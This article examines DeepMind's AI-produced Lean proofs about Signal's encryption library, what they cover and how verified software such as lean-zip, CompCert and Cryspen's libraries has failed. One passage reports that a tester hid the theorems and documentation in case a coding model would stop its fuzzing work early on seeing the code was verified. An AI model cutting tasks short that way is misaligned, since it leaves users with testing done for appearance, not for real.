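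According to a passage from DeepMind's post that Schneier quotes, the agents marked "just one percent of the codebase" for a second look by a person. Press reports differ on what this percentage measures. EconoTimes also describes it as a share of the codebase. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* treats it as a share of the 6.5 million lines of proof, which would be about 65,000 lines. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) gives the share of the codebase in one paragraph but reports in another that the agents ask humans to resolve about 1% of issues.

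"Codebase" most likely means the Lean files, because DeepMind explains in its next sentence that Lean checks the rest automatically. If so, people rechecked about 65,000 lines, two and a half times the trusted 26,000. It is odd that they needed to, since a proof the kernel has accepted needs no human approval.

The 26,000 figure and the 1% figure may describe nearly the same lines. The short description of the post by Kohli and Chaudhuri mentions over three million lines of proof, and 26,000 is a little under 0.9% of three million, which rounds to 1%. This would explain the discrepancy if somebody calculated the percentage when the proof was half its final length, but that is a guess. The 1% does not mean that 99% of Signal's code is proven safe, or that the agents were unsure about one theorem in a hundred.

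### Rechecking by outsiders

DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proofs with the kernels. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published results from such a check. Newzroom dot Africa encouraged security teams to replay the proofs, but it linked to a collection of AlphaProof Nexus results instead.

A proof can be rechecked within a day when enough people care about the result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By that evening Sutherland had run more than a dozen checks with an AI coding tool and reported the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files of the proof compiled. The main theorem used Lean's standard definition of the hypothesis,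 and the proof depended only on the three usual axioms. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean also accepted every file, although five needed a higher step limit.

The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimates that a full recheck needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. A laptop doesn't have that much, but a university department could easily provide it. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because the proof contains a kind of definition that version did not support. A failed recheck therefore doesn't always mean that a proof is wrong.

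Anyone rechecking the Signal proofs would also have to compile libsignal 0.105.4 and the test program with the same compiler and settings, and confirm that the result is identical to the program described in Lean. Proofs in pure mathematics don't need this step, but these theorems are about particular bytes. Without it, a proof might pass every kernel and still be about a file that nobody can trace back to Signal. If the build is reproducible, this is probably a few days' work for someone who knows both Rust and Lean, and it would give others an independent result, so they wouldn't have to trust DeepMind's report.

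## What the verification found

According to the Wired article that Schneier quotes, DeepMind's analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. A bug-hunting tool could report the same result even if it had missed many flaws. The systems in DARPA's contest, for example, missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws. The Signal result is stronger because the agents finished their proofs. If any sequence of messages could make the test program break a proved guarantee, the theorem would be false, and Lean should not have accepted a proof of it.

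The findings apply only to the guarantees in the theorems. A program that crashes whenever it receives a malformed message still keeps its data secret, so a theorem about secrecy alone would not expose the crash.

### A clean result for a heavily reviewed library

Few people expected the verification to find a disastrous flaw in libsignal. Researchers had studied the protocol for about ten years, and Bhargavan's company had helped check SPQR, its newest part. Even so, some flaws went undetected until shortly before DeepMind's project. *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) reported the three weaknesses in forward secrecy and compared its analysis with earlier ones that had missed them.

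Every earlier analysis in the comparison had simplified something. Analyses done by hand often left out the storage of keys for late messages. Of the computer-aided analyses, one covered at most three changes of direction in a conversation, another let the attacker steal only Diffie-Hellman keys, and none handled messages that arrive out of order.

ProVerif, the tool that Cheval and colleagues used, automatically found the weakness in the written specification. Its results gave only clues to the two weaknesses in Signal's implementation, which the researchers tracked down largely by hand. A proof about the compiled program does not depend on anyone following up such clues.

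Signal's developers had fixed all three weaknesses by April, so DeepMind's agents almost certainly examined a library that other people had recently improved. Their clean result is good news about Signal, but it is much less informative about how many flaws AlphaProof Code would find in less carefully reviewed software.

DeepMind also left libsignal's code unmodified, which affects how to interpret the absence of flaws. When a prover gets stuck on a case, somebody has to decide whether the code is wrong or the specification demands too much. Since the code stayed the same, any such conflict must have led to a change in the specification. Such a change is often right, as with the exception for late messages in the definition of forward secrecy. But the exceptions and conditions in the specifications are the best place to start looking for a weakness that the researchers misjudged.

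### Two old bugs, put back on purpose

To test whether their method would notice a flaw, DeepMind's researchers reintroduced, in isolated test builds, two real bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago. According to Antipov, one bug made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected.

A memory-safe language does not prevent either kind of mistake. A phone derives later keys from the session state, so saving a bad state can cause harm later. Public-key checks stop a phone from accepting keys it should reject, and they matter as much on later connections as on the first.

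EconoTimes reports that each bug violated a symbolic security theorem, so the guarantee failed even in a model that treats encryption as perfect. Handshake secrecy is the only symbolic guarantee EconoTimes names, so it is the most likely one to have failed in both cases, although the paper's ten theorems may include other symbolic ones. For each flawed build, the agents produced a proof that the build was insecure, and Lean checked it.

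Wired describes the outcome more weakly, saying that the protocol "could not be formally verified". This may just mean that the agents looked for a proof of security and did not find one. In that case, the theorem may be false, it may be true but too hard for the agents to prove, or they may have stopped too soon.

One counterexample is enough to prove that a general statement is false. The old midpoint formula provides a small one:

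```
theorem old_formula_fails :
    ∃ low high : Int32, low ≤ high ∧ ¬ low ≤ (low + high) / 2 :=
  ⟨1500000000, 1500000000, by decide +kernel⟩
```

The theorem states that there are two 32-bit integers, with low ≤ high, for which the formula gives a result below low (∃ means "there exist" and ¬ means "not"). The last line supplies the two numbers, and `decide +kernel` makes the kernel do the arithmetic. The result is −647,483,648, which is less than the low value of 1,500,000,000, so the kernel accepts the theorem. Because of this counterexample, no prover, however strong, could prove that the formula always works.

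For a protocol, the counterexample is a run of the program in which the guarantee fails even though the attacker does only what the model permits. This gives the developers a specific flaw to fix. If the agents had found neither a proof nor a disproof, an engineer would first have to find out whether the code was at fault.

The disproofs also show that the conditions of the disproved theorems do not contradict each other. To disprove a theorem, the agents must show that all its conditions can hold while its conclusion fails, which is impossible if the conditions conflict. The symbolic theorems that the two bugs violated therefore do not hold for every program.

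Wired also reports that the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal, whereas EconoTimes and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describe bugs restored to test copies. Restoring a bug is a better experiment if the rest of the code stays the same, because an old version differs from the current one in thousands of places, any of which might explain why a theorem no longer holds.

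### How much two bugs can show

The paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues describes this test under the heading "Finding Historical Bugs", which slightly overstates the result because the researchers had inserted the bugs themselves. People who know about a bug can easily, even unintentionally, write a specification that includes a property the bug violates. The test would have been more convincing if the researchers had finalized every specification before choosing the bugs.

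Two out of two is also a very small sample. A method that catches half of all such bugs would catch both a quarter of the time, and one that catches only 22% would do so about one time in twenty, since 0.22² ≈ 0.05. To rule out, with the same confidence, a method that misses more than 5% of bugs, researchers would need 59 bugs and no misses, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. These calculations are valid only if the bugs are chosen at random, and DeepMind's researchers picked theirs.

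Real mistakes by Signal's programmers are better test cases than invented ones. But people had already found these mistakes in other ways, and the main argument for formal verification is that it can catch flaws people overlook.

The reported disproofs do not test the computational theorems, including the one about forward secrecy. To disprove one of these, the agents would have to describe an attacker with limited computing time and prove that the attacker's advantage exceeds what the theorem allows, which requires calculating probabilities as well as finding a bad run. The two flaws that Cheval and colleagues found in Signal's implementation affected forward secrecy and had escaped years of review, so they would be good test cases unless they are the bugs that DeepMind restored.

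In a blind test, outsiders would prepare the builds and add flaws to some of them, and the team would not learn which ones until it had finished. For each build, the agents could return a proof of security, a disproof, or neither. A valid proof for a flawed build would mean the specification was missing something. The number of builds with neither would show how often the agents get stuck, which nobody can learn from two successes.

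A larger test could also include flaws that the theorems were not meant to exclude, such as a timing leak. The agents should still be able to prove the flawed build secure, since the leak violates none of the theorems. A few such examples would show Signal's users what "verified" leaves out more concretely than a list of exclusions does.

### Fifteen gaps in an earlier analysis

DeepMind's team also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, according to Antipov, who stresses that they were not in Signal's code. He does not name the analysis or say how serious the problems were or whether its authors replied.

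DeepMind's theorems about forward secrecy are computational, like the theorems in four other papers, so its researchers may have started from one of those papers. This is a guess, and not a reason to trust any of the four less. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues published the first analysis of Signal in 2017, and Joël Alwen, Sandro Coretti and Yevgeniy Dodis followed in 2019 with a formal definition of secure messaging. *A More Complete Analysis of the Signal Double Ratchet Algorithm*, by Bienstock, Fairoze and colleagues, then proposed a definition meant to hold whatever other protocols run alongside. A later paper, *On the Tight Security of the Double Ratchet*, examines how close the security bound for the whole protocol comes to the bounds for its components.

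"Gaps and errors" can cover both minor and serious problems. Someone writing out the midpoint proof might forget to explain why rounding down cannot push the result below low. One sentence fills that gap, and the theorem is still true. Applying the same proof to 32-bit integers is an error, because the theorem is false for them.

Other mistakes leave a cryptographic theorem roughly right but overstate the security it guarantees. Suppose a proof bounds an attacker's chance of success by n · Adv, where n is the number of conversations, but the correct bound is n² · Adv. With a billion conversations, the correct bound is a billion times larger. The attacker's chance might still be tiny, but users would have a much smaller safety margin than they had been told.

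The 15 problems probably did not include a fatal flaw in the Double Ratchet, because DeepMind's agents proved forward secrecy and post-compromise security for code that implements it. That proof would have been impossible if the design violated the definitions of those properties. The original theorems could still be partly wrong, for example if their guarantees were stronger than the ones DeepMind's agents proved or their assumptions were weaker.

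Unsurprisingly, such problems can survive publication. Cheval and colleagues consider the correctness of handwritten proofs "very difficult to ascertain" compared with that of computer-aided ones. A security proof can run to dozens of pages of similar-looking cases. Authors often work through one case and write that the others are similar, and a referee with several papers to read in a few weeks will usually accept that. In Lean, a prover has to supply an argument for every case.

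The count of 15 is weak evidence of how common such problems are, because it comes from one analysis and depends on how finely the researchers divided their findings. One missing assumption that affects five steps could count as one gap or as five.

Authors can still describe a computer-checked theorem as stronger than it is. An earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet in DY*, a framework for computer-aided protocol proofs, was described as proving post-compromise security, but Cheval and colleagues argue that it proved something weaker. Suppose a thief copies the contents of a phone at step 5 and then interferes with the conversation at every step except step 8. Under the usual definition, one undisturbed step is enough for the conversation to recover, so the key at step 10 is secret again. The weaker property protects that key only if the thief listens without interfering from step 5 to step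 10.

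## How verified software has failed

Programs with machine-checked proofs still have bugs. In the most closely studied cases, most of the bugs were in unproved code next to the proved part. In other cases, the theorem described the wrong property or the wrong hardware, and developers had left some proofs unchecked in at least one library.

### Unproved code around a proved core

The library lean-zip compresses files in common formats such as ZIP and gzip. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built it with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code between 19 February and 22 April 2026, in about 660 sessions. One of its main theorems amounts to

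D(C(x, n)) = x,

where C compresses, D decompresses, x is any data smaller than 2^30 bytes (about 1.07 billion) and n is any compression level. In other words, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. But a pair of functions that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, without saving a single byte. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

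In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the contradiction in Lean's kernel, describes testing how the library handled such files. He used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Before having Claude do this, he removed the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified led the model to stop early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs. It also made 48 files by hand, modeled on past flaws in zlib, the C library that lean-zip imitates.

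The test found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two flaws outside the proved part. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for basic tasks like reserving memory. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size of each byte array for bookkeeping. If a program tries to create an array of nearly 2^64 bytes, the sum wraps around, as in the midpoint example, and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The program may then write far past the end of that memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published.

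A hundred million runs is only about 2.5% of the number of possible four-byte files, so the clean result adds little to the theorem for data the theorem covers. It is more useful for malformed files, about which the theorem guarantees nothing. Gopinathan's account also shows how easily people lose track of what a proof covers. He describes the code he left in place, including the archive handling, as purely verified, then explains a few paragraphs later that the archive reader had no theorems.

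An older, broader study also found most of its bugs in unproved code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each system to its network, disk and clients. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the proved protocols.

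Many of these bugs came from assumptions that seem harmless. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice, but real networks sometimes do. The researchers then built tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Because that boundary is small, testing it thoroughly takes little work compared with the proof.

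### The wrong property or the wrong hardware

*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens (2017), described a flaw in WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. The flaw, known as KRACK, is in the four-message handshake that a device and a network use to agree on a key. Other researchers had proved this handshake secure in 2005. They proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is, and KRACK contradicts neither result.

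The proofs about Wi-Fi did not model what a device does with a key after receiving it. The Wi-Fi standard allowed a device to install the same key a second time, which reset the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. Suppose a toy cipher adds a secret number to each message and mistakenly uses 40 twice. The messages 12 and 17 become 52 and 57. An eavesdropper who sees both can tell that the messages differ by 5 without learning the 40. Real encryption fails in a similar way when a counter repeats, so messages can leak even though the key stays secret, as the theorem guaranteed.

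Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger proved the repaired protocol secure in a much more detailed model, which included the installation of keys. The method could have dealt with KRACK from the start if anyone had thought to include that step.

AI-written software has had the same trouble on a smaller scale. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that tests with known answers, trials with other programs or human review of the specifications caught some defects that its proof tool missed. In one case, an agent put two values in the wrong order while deriving keys for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote computers. Every proof passed because no specification ruled out the mistake, and the handshake completed. The first encrypted packet then failed because the program at the other end, OpenSSH, used the right order.

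Hardware can also differ from its description in a proof. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that information moves between programs only as its security policy permits. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) reports that, five years after that proof, the Spectre flaw in processors turned out to violate this property. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next, and the work they discard after a wrong guess can leave measurable traces. A fair defense of the theorem is that it covered only information passed through storage, not through timing, but users' secrets could still leak.

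### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, of Symbolic Software, accused Cryspen of overstating what its proofs established. Cryspen publishes libcrux, a Rust library of cryptographic algorithms, and a related library, hpke-rs. It had also worked on Signal's post-quantum ratchet. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. Eleven of the 13 were new.

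One of the nine, a byte-order error that appeared only on some hardware, had already caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, took the blame for the bug, which was in fallback code that never ran on the modern ARM machines he tested on. Symbolic Software (2026) complained that Cryspen had not announced the problem to its users, who could learn of it only from an entry in RustSec, a public database of flaws in Rust packages. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly takes Kobeissi's side.

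In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied on 12 February that the library was young and only partly verified, and that Cryspen documents which modules it has proved. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the tools that translate Rust for the prover. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one.

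Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) answered the same day with three. ("CE Labs" is the firm's name for Cryspen.) The first was in the specification of ML-KEM, the algorithm that Signal uses against quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens some numbers before sending them, and the receiver has to expand them again. To expand a d-bit number y, the receiver computes 3329 · y / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same effect by first adding half the divisor. For d = 4 the divisor is 16, so it should add 8. The specification added 1,664, which is the right number for a different formula. With y = 1, the results before rounding down are:

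- correct: (3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.56…, which gives 208
- specification: (3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.06…, which gives 312

Cryspen's program correctly computed 208. Anyone who tried to prove that it met the specification would have failed and, on investigating, found the mistake in the specification within minutes. But the project's settings made F*, the proof language, accept the relevant module's proofs without checking them, and the error had been there since August 2024. The second bug, a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM encryption, survived for the same reason.

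The third was a false lemma (a helper theorem), which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. These numbers can be as large as 4,095, but one bit can hold only 0 or 1. Somebody had apparently copied the lemma from a similar function without changing the limit. The checker skipped the module by default because it was on a list of slow modules, although Cryspen's documentation listed it as fully verified.

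Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no automated job that turned on the full check. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before anyone merges a proposed change. Both accounts could be true if the automatic check ran on every change but skipped the slow modules. In that case, developers would have seen a success message even though the check had covered less code than they thought.

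A week later Symbolic Software (2026) also reported a wrong specification for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. The error made some of the axioms behind the proofs false. The firm also found two places where the running ML-DSA code did not follow the official standard. Cryspen had fixed both by 6 March.

Bhargavan's statement about verified code is true on a narrow reading, since none of the first three bugs made the program give a wrong answer. However, it is hard to call code verified when nobody has checked the proof, or when the specification describes a different function. Kobeissi is right about the documentation. His firm has a commercial interest, since it sells cryptographic audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May, but anyone can check the constant 1,664 with a calculator.

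Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon, however, documented more carefully what its proofs cover and ran them automatically, which takes far less work than writing the proofs. The Ethereum Foundation reached a similar view after studying SP1 Hypercube, software from the company Succinct that produces evidence that a computation ran correctly. Reviewers had found gaps beyond the known limits of its verification, and the foundation recommended explaining more clearly what such proofs cover.

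### How the proved parts have held up

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. Xuejun Yang and colleagues included it in the best-known test of this kind, reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program gave different results, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

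"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code errors came from parts without a proof, and its developers fixed them. After that, about six years of processor time revealed no more wrong code from CompCert. In the other compilers, the researchers kept finding errors in the optimization stages, which had been proved correct in CompCert. CompCert optimizes less than its main competitors, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Still, the difference was large, and few other studies have run the same test on proved and unproved programs that do the same job.

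One problem with CompCert was that its description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced instructions that no PowerPC could execute. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected them, so the mistake did no harm.

Other researchers later found errors in the verified part of CompCert too. According to *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security*, Kang and colleagues found one bug in a verified analysis whose specification was too weak, and another in a verified helper function whose proof relied on a false axiom.

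Bhargavan gives figures for HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers proved 245,000 lines of F*, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also needs 1,800 lines of unproved C, about 1.3% of the total. In nine years, the developers found errors in the specifications twice. Bugs in the unproved C were more common, and users usually noticed them on machines the developers had not tested. Bhargavan is describing his own project, but outsiders have read and run the code for years, so many mistakes in the proved part would have been hard to hide.

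### What could still go wrong for Signal

DeepMind's theorems are about machine code, so they avoid a source of error in Cryspen's proofs, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust for the prover. Symbolic Software (2026) counts 35 unproved steps in that tool, any of which could change what the program means. Microsoft's SymCrypt team acknowledges in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) that its theorems also rely on translation programs, Charon and Aeneas. DeepMind's theorems rely on the description of AArch64, which could contain an omission like the one in CompCert's description of PowerPC. No assembler would catch it, because the instructions already exist and the proof would be wrong about what they do.

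Skipped checks are also unlikely to be a problem, since Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted a proof only after Lean's kernel had checked it. That check makes mistakes like the 1,664 much less likely to survive, because the code already worked and a specification that contradicted it could not have been proved. Specifications that demand too little remain a risk.

Wrong assumptions about the network, like those Chapar's developers made, are less of a risk here. Signal's attacker controls the network and can repeat, delay or drop any message, so the theorems must also hold when these things happen by accident. DeepMind's agents also proved the main message guarantees for the handshake and the Triple Ratchet together, so those theorems would cover a flaw like KRACK, which arose between agreeing on a key and using it. The agents could still have missed a different property that nobody wrote down.

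The proofs do little to prevent the most common cause of failure in verified software, which is errors in the unproved code around it, such as the rest of Signal's phone apps. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* lists the same kind of risk for SymCrypt, whose theorems hold only if the calling program meets each function's conditions. An error like the byte-order error in libcrux could also recur. That error was in a cryptographic component, and DeepMind's proofs assume such components are sound. It also appeared only on certain hardware, and the proofs cover a single build.

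Given this record, the next serious flaw in Signal is more likely to be in the apps, in a cryptographic component or in a build for another kind of phone than in the 140,000 instructions that the agents verified. Ordinary testing is good at finding flaws in those other places. Fuzzing found the fault in lean-zip's archive reader in a weekend, and users found most of the bugs in HACL* by running it on unusual machines.

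## What proofs cost, and how other projects compare

Before AI systems could write proofs, the usual example of how much work formal verification takes was seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel) of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a research group in Sydney completed a proof that the C code meets its specification. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). How widely other projects can repeat the Signal result depends on how much AI has changed those figures, and for which programs.

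A second kernel would have taken less work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who reported the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), spent about nine of the proof's 20 person-years on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 on seL4 itself. The group, Trustworthy Systems, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming, and thinks it could repeat the job in fewer than 10.

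This was not an outrageous price for software that has to be very secure. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. For seL4 that would be about $8.7 million, and the certificate would give less assurance than the proof. But most programs are far longer than seL4's 8,700 lines. At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, a program of 200,000 lines would take about 460 person-years to verify.

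### From 20 person-years to 20 person-weeks

DeepMind's five researchers spent four weeks on Signal, or 20 person-weeks if all of them worked full time. The seL4 project took 20 person-years, which is 52 times as much, but this ratio doesn't measure how much work AI saved. The seL4 total includes nine person-years spent on tools, whereas DeepMind's apparently leaves out the work of building AlphaProof Code. Counting only the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proof lowers the ratio to about 29. The Signal team could also draw on ten years of published research about the protocol.

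The theorems also differ. The seL4 proof shows that the code carries out every operation as specified. DeepMind's theorems show that a program protects messages in certain ways, which is harder to define but leaves much of the program's other behavior unverified. Nobody has verified the same program to the same standard with and without AI, so there is no reliable estimate of how much work AI saves. It probably saves a lot, since twenty person-weeks would have been very little for any proof about 140,000 instructions a few years ago.

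Comparing proof lengths is even less useful. The Signal proofs have about 46 lines per instruction, and seL4's have 23 per line of C, but a line of C can become one instruction or many. A single command like `omega` can also replace a page of small steps, and an AI agent has little reason to be brief when nobody will read the result.

People made this kind of comparison before AI was involved. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, criticizes a table from a peer-reviewed paper. The table gives 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, seven for a later system called SeKVM and five for one called Ironclad, so verification seems to have become three or four times as efficient. Heiser has a stake in this, since seL4 comes out worst, but he is right to object. A lower ratio can come from better tools,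 a more compact proof language or a weaker theorem, and readers cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

### The computing bill

The Signal proofs required computing as well as human labor, and DeepMind has not disclosed what it spent on computing. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that Google told Wired the approach is computationally demanding. Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, told the magazine that there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. His assessment is more cautious than the paper's conclusion that AI can make verification practical for real-world systems, though both can be true.

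It is almost impossible to estimate the cost of the proofs from their length. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. If a line of Lean averages 15 tokens, 6.5 million lines contain about 100 million. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, writing them out once would cost about $1,000. But the agents must have processed far more text than this, including failed attempts and Lean's error messages. The bill would be about $100,000 if the finished proofs were 1% of the total, and about $10 million if they were 0.01%. Many software companies could afford $100,000 for their most important code, but very few would pay $10 million, particularly if they had to pay again after an update.

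### SymCrypt and the translation of Rust into Lean

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, gives better evidence of how the effort needed for proofs has changed, because the same project verified similar code before and after AI agents became useful. An early task, verifying a part of ML-KEM that multiplies polynomials quickly, took about six months. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that by September 2026 an agent could specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, with a few more days for human review. It gives no productivity figure because the team was also improving its other tools.

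The project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to one. It covers code that Microsoft had already deployed, including SHA-3 and ML-KEM, and new experimental code for other algorithms. The researchers found minor flaws in the deployed code. For each algorithm, they translated the official standard into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They then ran the Lean version on the standard's published test cases and proved general facts about it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. These checks would probably catch an error like the wrong constant in the specification in Cryspen's library.

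Microsoft's proofs start from Rust source code, which a program called Aeneas translates into Lean. The toy key chain, in which each value is the middle four digits of the previous value's square, can show how this works. In Rust, a function that moves the chain forward might look like this:

```
fn advance(chain: &mut u64) {
    *chain = (*chain * *chain / 100) % 10_000;
}
```

It overwrites the number it receives. For 5731, dividing the square by 100 and rounding down leaves 328,443, and the last four digits are 8443. Aeneas would translate the function into something like this, slightly simplified:

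```
def advance (chain : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let square ← chain * chain
  let shifted ← square / 100#u64
  shifted % 10000#u64
```

The Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one without overwriting anything, so a prover doesn't have to check whether another part of the program changed the number in the meantime. Rust's rule against two parts of a program changing the same data at once makes this simplification possible. `Result` means the function returns either a number or a failure. The multiplication fails if the square does not fit in 64 bits, so a prover has to show that the square fits, which is easy for any chain value below 10,000. The theorem to prove would be that for every such value the function succeeds and returns the right four digits.

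SymCrypt's proofs are about source code, so a failed proof can be traced to a line that a programmer wrote, unlike a failed proof about machine code. The theorems cover code for both Intel-compatible and ARM processors, assuming the compiler translates it correctly for each.

The translated Lean function has no memory, though, so a theorem about it cannot state that the old value, 5731, is gone from the phone after 8443 replaces it. Signal's forward secrecy depends on that erasure. A theorem about the compiled program can require it because DeepMind's description of the processor includes memory. Aeneas also cannot translate code that runs several tasks at once on shared data, and it supports only some of the code in which programmers have switched off Rust's safety rules. People have to write Lean descriptions of the unsupported functions by hand, and users have to trust those descriptions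 as well as the translator.

Hax, another translator, can produce Lean or F*. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in formal proofs, used both Hax and Aeneas on Rust libraries such as Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which produce cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. One error in that code could make all the evidence worthless without anyone noticing. The company's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes the aim as connecting the translated code to existing Lean libraries of specifications. One mundane problem was that the tools and libraries did not all use the same version of Lean. A company verifying its own code can expect to spend time on problems like this, which a count of proof lines does not measure.

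### Cryspen and Signal Shot

Signal's developers were using machine-checked proofs before DeepMind's project. When Signal announced its post-quantum ratchet, SPQR, in October 2025, it described how Cryspen's tool Hax translated the ratchet's Rust code into F*. The proofs showed, among other things, that the code would not stop with an error, and Signal set them to rerun automatically when developers changed the code. Separate ProVerif models covered the security of the design.

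These guarantees were narrower than DeepMind's, since a ratchet that never crashes can still leak keys. They also covered only SPQR's own code, so they did not prevent the later decryption failures, which came from a byte-order error in the underlying cryptographic library. But the programmers could run these proofs themselves during their ordinary work.

Signal Shot, which began in April 2026, is a more ambitious project of the same kind. The partners are Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In slides from before the launch, de Moura described the plan to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and then have AI help prove it correct in Lean. He was encouraged by lean-zip, a compression library that an AI agent had written and verified, and argued that the obstacle was now "platform readiness" rather than the AI's ability. DeepMind's result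 supports his view of AI's ability, and Runtime Verification's experience with mismatched versions fits his view of the platform.

In slides for the foundation, Tegmark (2026) describes the first stage as verifying PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR using abstract models of these protocols and their attackers. The foundation's published Lean work on PQXDH belongs to this stage. Runtime Verification writes that the foundation is paying for the work and that the company plans to take part. Signal Shot therefore seems to have most of the code left to verify, while DeepMind's agents reached the compiled program within seven months of its launch.

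Dropping Signal Shot for that reason would be a mistake. A proof about the Rust source would be easier for Signal's engineers to maintain, and it would extend to the iPhone and Android builds for anyone willing to trust the compiler. The project would also produce a second set of specifications to check against DeepMind's. The Beneficial AI Foundation could start that comparison now with its models of PQXDH, before anyone translates any Rust.

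### One simple property for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, 19 days before DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs that cover far more software than the Signal proofs but guarantee something much simpler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that constantly fuzzes open-source programs.

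Fuzzing a library requires an entry point, a short piece of code that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB.

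The proofs also uncovered bugs that Google's machines had not found in years of testing the affected libraries. This result is more informative than the absence of new flaws in Signal, because it shows that attempting a proof can find mistakes that large-scale testing has missed.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, or about 750,000 per entry point, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits Claude with a billion lines for the same project. The larger number may include discarded drafts, but that is a guess.

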